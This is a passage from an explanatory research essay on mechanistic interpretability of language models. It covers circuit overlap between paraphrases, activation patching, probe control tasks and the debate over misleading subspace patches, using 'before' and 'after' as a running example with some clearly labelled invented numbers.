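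Running one wording's circuit on another wording is a more direct test than counting shared connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for variants of several tasks, whose circuits overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average. In a task about linking things with their properties, two variants had circuits that overlapped by 0.46. On the first variant, its own circuit reached a faithfulness of 93%, but the second variant's circuit reached only 39%. On the second variant, its own circuit reached 108% and the first variant's circuit reached 96%. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

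### The same sum in a different order

The sums 1,234 + 56 and 56 + 1,234 have the same answer, which makes them a closer parallel to the converse than most rewordings. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested how Gemma-2-2b handles such pairs. Sun sorted addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight, and gave every connection a score for each group:

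c(e) = average change in the model's performance after ablating connection e.

Comparing two groups by the rank correlation of these scores avoids choosing a cut-off. At a required correlation of 0.4, all 64 groups formed a single family, so the model handles all the problems in a partly shared way. When the required correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.53, the problems with the longer number first separated from those with the longer number second. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, so it evidently doesn't treat the two orders as the same problem.

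Sun found something similar with parentheses, which never change the value of an expression built only from "not", "True" and "False". But phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them.

Parentheses can change the value of an expression that contains "and". For example, "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. A model that uses different circuits for these two expressions may be right to do so. Stability is desirable only when the meaning stays the same, so a study of paraphrase also needs a comparison in which the meaning changes, such as swapping "before" for "after".

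### The same number in the middle, different answers at the end

Two wordings of a prompt can produce similar representations deep inside a model and still lead to different answers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B, in five different wordings, how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Venkatesh used the logit lens to see which number the model favoured before and after the MLP in layer 26, near the end of the network.

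| Phrasing | Before the MLP | After the MLP | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "how many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| list first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The model has the right number going into layer 26 with both the original phrasing and the "how many" phrasing, but the MLP replaces it with 14 in only one of them. Venkatesh concludes that something earlier in the network determines whether this happens.

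The two states probably weren't identical, since the logit lens shows only the highest-scoring number, and vectors that favour the same number can differ in many other ways. The MLP also pushed towards the wrong answer in both cases, by 1.75 logits for the original phrasing and 1.06 for "how many", so the difference may be one of degree. With only one prompt per phrasing, it is hard to know how general the pattern is. Still, finding "concert" at a late layer for two wordings of a before/after question would not establish that the model is in the same state, or even that it will give the same answer.

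### The same heads with a different starting point

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated and extended an earlier study of prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training. A typical prompt states that Google developed the iPhone and then repeats the start of that sentence, so the model can either copy "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small gave the true answer only 5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the figure rose to 50%. The two sets of prompts were not otherwise identical, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the wording, since a question gives the model no half-finished sentence to complete by copying.

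The earlier study had identified two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that work against copying. Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied the attention of these heads to the false word by five. True answers rose from 5% to 46% with the repeated sentence and from 50% to 94% with the question. (These percentages leave out answers that were neither the true nor the false word, which became common with the question.)

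The researchers also replaced the prompt's opening word, "Redefine". The intervention raised the share of true answers from 2% to 31% with "Review" and from 6% to 50% with "Validate", and they conclude that the effect of the heads depends largely on this word. But the intervention multiplied the odds of a true answer by about 16 for both the repeated sentence and the question, and by 13 to 23 for the other opening words. So the two heads may have had a fairly constant effect, while the wording mostly changed how strongly the model tended to copy without the intervention.

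However, the same intervention had little effect on prompts about most topics other than cars, computers and telecommunications, where product names often include the maker's name. The team also found no similarly specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Patching from one wording into another

None of these results shows whether activations are interchangeable. The closest test is another experiment by Feldhus and colleagues, but it changed the form of the answer as well as the wording. They took the components that a model uses both to give a rating from 1 to 5 and to answer in words such as "yes" or "no", and copied their activations from a prompt that called for a 5 into one that called for a negative answer.

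In Qwen2.5-7B, this patching flipped the answer in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it flipped 97% of the answers about similarity but fewer than 1% of those about what follows from what. The patched components belonged to both circuits in every case, so sharing components did not guarantee that their activations were interchangeable. The researchers think that the judgement is the same in both formats and that later heads sometimes fail to turn it into the required word, but they acknowledge that the activations could instead be specific to the format.

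A patch may also fail for a simpler reason. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compared a model's activations for the same texts under two instructions, such as naming the topic and naming the emotion. The researchers fitted increasingly flexible formulas to convert one set of activations into the other, and tested them by patching the converted activations into the model. Adding the same vector to every activation explained the largest share of the difference, but formulas that also mixed the activations' dimensions more closely reproduced the model's behaviour under the second instruction. The fitted formulas stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded the second instruction.

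"Before" and "prior to" might likewise leave activations that carry the same order but differ by a roughly constant amount. A researcher could correct for this before patching:

h_corrected = h_prior + (average h_before − average h_prior).

Each average should cover many pairs of events, with each event coming first equally often, because otherwise the correction could contain the answer. If only the corrected patch works, the model stores the same information in a slightly shifted form.

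### What to expect for "prior to" and for the converse

These results suggest that replacing a word with a synonym will preserve most of the circuit's components and a somewhat smaller share of its connections. If "prior to" replaces "before", the early layers will probably differ somewhat, because the model has to combine "prior" and "to" to get the phrase's meaning. It can first do this at "to", so later heads would have to attend to that position instead of to "before". After that, the two circuits could be nearly identical.

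Even a perfect overlap between the circuits for the two wordings would be weak evidence that the model understands the phrase, since a model that relies on the order in which events are mentioned would also use the same circuit for both.

The converse is a harder test because it changes both the connective and the mention order but not the right answer. It also reverses which event's vector can include information about the other. The results on addition and on the order of names suggest that mention order alone can change a circuit, or at least how well it works.

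For the converse, activations should not be interchangeable throughout the model, because patching a head that carries only the connective should disrupt the answer. It is therefore more useful to find the layer at which activations become interchangeable. If this happens well before the model produces its answer, the two sentences probably lead to a shared representation of which event came first. If it happens only where the model chooses the word "concert", the model may compute the same answer in two separate ways.

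## How can grasp of meaning be told apart from memorised word patterns?

An attention head that responds the same way to "before" and "prior to" may represent their shared meaning, or it may just have learned to respond to two strings that occur in similar sentences. Synonyms alone can't settle this because they only vary the wording, so another test is needed that keeps the same word but changes its meaning.

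### Crossing words with meaning

"Before" and "after" have uses that don't express a time order. A witness can appear before the judge, a nurse can look after a patient, and a parade can be named after a concert. The table compares four texts with "The concert took place before the parade". The last three columns show the behaviour of three idealised components. One responds to the token "before", one to the relation "earlier than", and one to which event came first.

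| New text | What changes | Token "before" | Relation "earlier than" | Which event came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concert took place prior to the parade. | word only | changes | same | same |
| The concert took place before the judge. | meaning of "before" | same | disappears | disappears |
| The parade took place before the concert. | order of the events, same words | same | same | changes |
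| The parade took place after the concert. | word and mention order, same events first | changes | changes | same |

"Tracking meaning" can therefore refer to tracking the relation, which is the meaning of the connective, or to knowing that the concert came first, which requires the meaning of the whole sentence. Reversing the events separates these two, but it doesn't separate the relation from the token "before", which is still there and still means "earlier than". Only the top two rows separate the relation from the token.

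"Named after" is an imperfect control because it hints at which event came first. A parade named after a concert usually got its name when the concert already existed, so a model can reasonably guess that the concert is older. "Looked after" and "before the judge" contain no such hint.

Language models seem to handle words and meanings partly in separate components, at least when they copy text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from others that copy whole words or concepts. Models need the token heads to repeat nonsense and the concept heads to translate words. When the researchers ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model could similarly have one head for the token "before" and another for its meaning, and a prompt with the usual wording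 would involve both.

### Events with no familiar order

A model may also ignore the connective and rely on the order in which such events usually happen. There are three ways to prevent this, and each has a drawback.

Using invented events, such as the Wugfest and Daxday of Brubaker and colleagues, rules out memories of the events themselves but not guesses based on the form of a name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, asked models about invented people, for example where they were born. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, still gave thousands of answers that stayed the same when the question was reworded, because a Korean-sounding name suggests South Korea. The ending of "Wugfest" might likewise suggest something, so each name has to appear as the earlier event as often as the later one. Invented names also make the text unnatural and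 usually take up several tokens, so a model that fails may have had trouble with the names rather than with "before".

Real events with no usual order, such as putting on a hat and a scarf, keep the text natural, but it is hard to be sure that a pair has no usual order. People may write "hat and scarf" more often than "scarf and hat", and a model could learn that pattern, so every pair has to appear in both orders.

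The third control uses sentences that contradict routine, such as "They ate the meal before they cooked it". Routine suggests the wrong answer here, so a model that answers correctly must have used the text. A wrong answer, however, doesn't show that the model ignored the text. Suppose the model is asked which came first, and routine adds 2.0 to the logit of "cooking" relative to "eating", while the order stated in the text adds or subtracts 1.2 (invented numbers). The logit difference is 3.2 when the text follows routine and 0.8 when it contradicts routine. The model answers "cooking" both times, although the text moved the logit difference by 2.4. The shift in logit difference is therefore more informative than accuracy.

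Odd sentences also activate components that respond to oddness, such as the later heads that Lee and colleagues found using nonsensical "because" sentences. In the same experiments, the odd word also strongly affected GPT-2's predictions in the early layers. An experimenter who patches between a normal and an absurd sentence about a meal could easily mistake such components for ones that carry order. Swapping "before" and "after" in sentences about hats and scarves, where neither order is absurd, helps tell them apart. A component that carries order should respond to the swap in both cases, whereas one that detects absurdity should respond only to the meal.

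### Recalled facts and memorised strings

A model that answers correctly after a paraphrase may still be relying on memory. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a sequence of training tokens, from factual memorisation, where it reproduces the content in different words. Models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it. A model that has learned the order of two treaties this way could answer correctly whatever connective the question used, even if it had none.

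An early experiment looked for a difference inside GPT-2 XL between memory for word patterns and memory for facts. It used about 40 prompts of three types: strings such as ".co.uk" and the digits of pi, stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and facts such as the capital of Wales. The experimenter corrupted one word of each prompt with noise, then patched the normal states back in to see roughly which layers moved the word's influence to the end of the prompt. This happened around layers 7 to 13 of 48 for the strings, 15 to 22 for the stock phrases and 25 to 35 for the facts.

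The model seemed to retrieve memorised strings earlier than facts. But the strings were also easier to complete, which is hard to separate from memorisation because a memorised string is always easy for the model to complete. The facts also tended to have more words between the noised word and the end, although a few checks suggested that this made little difference.

Later work has not reliably located memorised text in particular layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises conflicting results in which some researchers traced verbatim memory to the lower layers, while others reduced it by switching off attention in the highest ones. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) looked for circuits instead, using 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125m, a small open model, continued word for word. Circuits that could start reciting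 a passage could also continue it, while others could only continue it. The circuits that prevented recitation also worked on computer code, emails and web pages, whereas those that caused it depended more on the type of text. So even verbatim memory seems to involve several mechanisms.

Saynova and colleagues give the most useful warning for a study of "before" and "after". They sorted GPT-2 XL's predictions into exact recall, guesses from surface cues, random guesswork and ordinary text without facts, then applied the same method of adding noise and restoring states to each group. Earlier researchers had concluded that MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, store facts. The effect of restoring states peaked clearly there only for exact recall. When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 examples of recall with 670 of the two kinds of guess, the average still showed the peak,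 although the guesses did not support it.

A researcher who averages over every before/after question that a model answers correctly could mistake a date-recall circuit for one that processes "before" and "after". This could happen if, for example, a third of the answers come from memorised dates and have large effects inside the model. It is safer to analyse invented events, dated events and routines separately, and to check whether the same attention heads matter in each.

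### Did the probe learn it, or did the model?

A probe trained to read "earlier" or "later" from sentences with "before" and "after" only has to tell the two words apart. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model grasps their meaning, especially since a powerful enough probe could learn almost any labelling of words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training a second probe on meaningless labels. Their main task was to label words by part of speech, using 45 labels. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by memorising a label for each word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

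selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly everything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

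*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because real labels depend on context. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the task reduces to memorising a list. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.5% on such a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

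The simplest form of the method, which gives each word a random label, doesn't work for "before" and "after". With two labels, the words either get the same one, which makes the task trivial, or different ones, which recreates the real task under other names. The control needs to target the shortcut that a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, so they detect more than position. A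 probe for which event came first would need similar controls for mention order and for the connective.

A more direct test uses connectives left out of the probe's training data. A researcher can subtract the average activation for "after" from the average for "before", then check whether "prior to" and "following" fall on the correct sides of the resulting direction. A probe trained on random labels would classify new connectives correctly only by chance. If each connective had an even chance, a set of five would all be correct once in 32 attempts, and a set of ten once in 1,024.

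Those odds are too generous because words with similar meanings occur in similar sentences, and so have similar vectors even before the model processes them. Running the same test on these initial vectors gives a baseline. If the direction works just as well there, the deeper layers added nothing to the result. The test should also include "looked after", which should fall on neither side, and perhaps texts without any time words, like those Gupta and Shenk obtained by banning such words.

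### A patch that works for the wrong reason

A direction that extends to new connectives may still not affect the answer, so the next step is to test this by patching it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can change the answer even if the unpatched model never uses the direction.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

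h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The output normally comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because its weight in the output is zero. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, so the direction seems to carry the input. In fact, the patch worked because the change in the disconnected unit between the two runs activated the dormant one.

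A direction for "before" could mislead in the same way. Part of it might differ between "before" and "after" without affecting anything later in the model, and another part might affect the answer without normally responding to either word.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task in which the model must predict who receives the drink. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the intended effect on the answer. They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, first in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to this task, and then in the residual stream just after that MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, as a share of its normal value. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

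| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have roughly the same effect. In the MLP, the direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. Researchers should be suspicious when patching a single direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation it belongs to.

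Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test from the table to the small network and find that the third unit also fails, although it is the one the network actually uses. Removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. The mathematics is right, though Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the three units' roles are somewhat arbitrary in such a small network.

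Wu and colleagues also dispute the measure, because the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise Makelov and colleagues' experiments on recalled facts for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts. They insist on fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on different ones.

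The two teams agree about GPT-2 itself, since Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the order of the names in the residual stream around layer 8 and almost nothing in the MLP. The two teams disagree about whether a patch that works through an unusual route is misleading or just a fact about the network. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) sensibly propose judging this by what the researcher wants to claim. An unusual route doesn't weaken the claim that a direction *can* control the answer, but it undermines the claim that the model normally uses that direction.

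Unusual states are also hard to avoid, and Grant and colleagues give a simple geometric reason. If a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from its centre.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen tested how often such patches go wrong by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, and switching them off showed which patches had depended on them. For the types of pathway that push neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful DAS patches worked mainly through a planted pathway when the task was to choose between "he" and "she". On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, which has a strong signal of its own for that task, but much higher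 in the larger models. The distance between patched and normal activations did not reliably identify the bad patches, some of which were closer to normal than the good ones.

In unmodified models, the problem seems rarer. At most 0.8% of the successful patches from standard methods depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of DAS's 154 successes looked suspicious when Liu and Chen prevented it from using the main direction for verb agreement. Their check misses nearly all pathways that use normal neuron values in abnormal combinations, so the true rate could be higher.

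The difference between the average activations for "before" and "after" is probably safer to use than an optimised direction, because it isn't chosen for its effect on the answer. Patching a whole attention head is safer still, but it can't show which part of the head's output matters.

### Testing one head

These controls can be combined into one test. Suppose a researcher wants to know what information a head carries when the model reads "The concert took place before the parade. The event that came first was the". Without patching, the logit difference in favour of "concert" is 2.0. The researcher then patches in the head's output from other texts at the final "the" only, so the texts can differ in length. The table shows how much each patch lowers the logit difference for two heads. The heads and all the numbers are invented.

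| Text that supplies the patch | What it tests | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concert took place after the parade. | before/after | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The concert took place following (or: subsequent to) the parade. | held-out synonyms | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The parade took place after the concert. | converse | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The parade was named after the concert. | same word, other meaning | 0.0 | 1.0 |

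The usual comparison, in the first row, doesn't distinguish the heads. Head A's results support the meaning explanation, because it lowers the score whenever the other text puts the parade first, whichever connective is used, and has almost no effect when the concert comes first. Head B's results support token matching, because it responds to "after" wherever the word occurs and hardly at all to its synonyms.

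The "named after" text mentions the parade first so that any inference about which event is older agrees with the original text. If the model infers that the concert is older, a head that carries the order of the events should still leave the answer unchanged. If the names were swapped, the model could infer that the parade is older, and Head A might look like a token matcher even if it carries the order of the events.

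A head that carries the relation "later than" would resemble Head A for the synonyms and Head B for the converse. Such a head could have a high or low value in the "named after" row, so "looked after" would be a better control. Head A may also just pass on the finished answer, and asking the model which event came last would help show whether it does. The researcher should also confirm that the model answers correctly when the text uses "following". If it doesn't, the 0.1 for Head B may only mean that the model handles the synonym poorly.

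### How sure can one be of the numbers?

Suppose the 1.0 for Head A's synonyms is the average of 240 measurements, from 40 pairs of events in each of six templates, such as "X took place following Y" and "Following Y, X took place". If the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval is 1.0 ± 0.1.

That interval would be right if the 240 measurements were independent, but those that share a template tend to resemble each other. Suppose the averages for the six templates are 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.47, and the 95% interval based on six values is 1.0 ± 0.5, which is five times as wide. In general, if T templates are each combined with the same I pairs of events, the variance of the overall average is

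σ²_templates / T + σ²_items / I + σ²_rest / (T · I).

Adding more pairs of events shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. For a claim about wording, twenty templates with twelve pairs each would usually be better than six with forty. Liu and Chen similarly warn that their averages don't come from independent repetitions, because their experimental configurations share prompts.

If the template that averages 0.1 is the one that starts with "Following", the head may handle the synonym only when the connective comes between the events, and the overall average of 1.0 would not show this.

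Choosing the head with the largest measured effect adds another source of error, because some of that effect is probably due to luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the head with one set of templates and events and estimating its effect with another. Makelov and colleagues did the same with their directions, testing them on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

### A scale rather than a line

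One objection is that no test of this kind separates meaning from pattern, because they differ only in degree. An attention head that responds to a dozen connectives, ignores the "after" in "looked after" and accounts for the clause's position could be following a very long list of patterns. A language model learns everything from patterns in text, so any grasp of meaning it has must consist of sufficiently general patterns. Children who can put socks and boots in order, but not hats and scarves, are also somewhere between memorising patterns and grasping meaning.

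The objection is a good reason not to conclude from Head A's results that a model "understands time". But the two heads still differ, because Head A keeps working when "following" replaces "after" and Head B doesn't. The tests can support narrower claims, such as that a head's effect doesn't depend on the token "after", that it extends to certain connectives the researcher didn't use to find the head, or that it doesn't come from memories of particular events, since the events were invented. If the head later failed on "once", that would limit the scope of such a claim, but the claim would still hold for "following".

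"Because" would be an especially demanding test. In "The parade stopped because the bridge collapsed", the collapse came first, but no word in the sentence states a time. If an attention head identified using "before" and "after" also represented that order, a list of time words could not explain it. A memorised word pattern would have to cover causes and their effects too, and it would then predict much the same behaviour as a grasp of the meaning.
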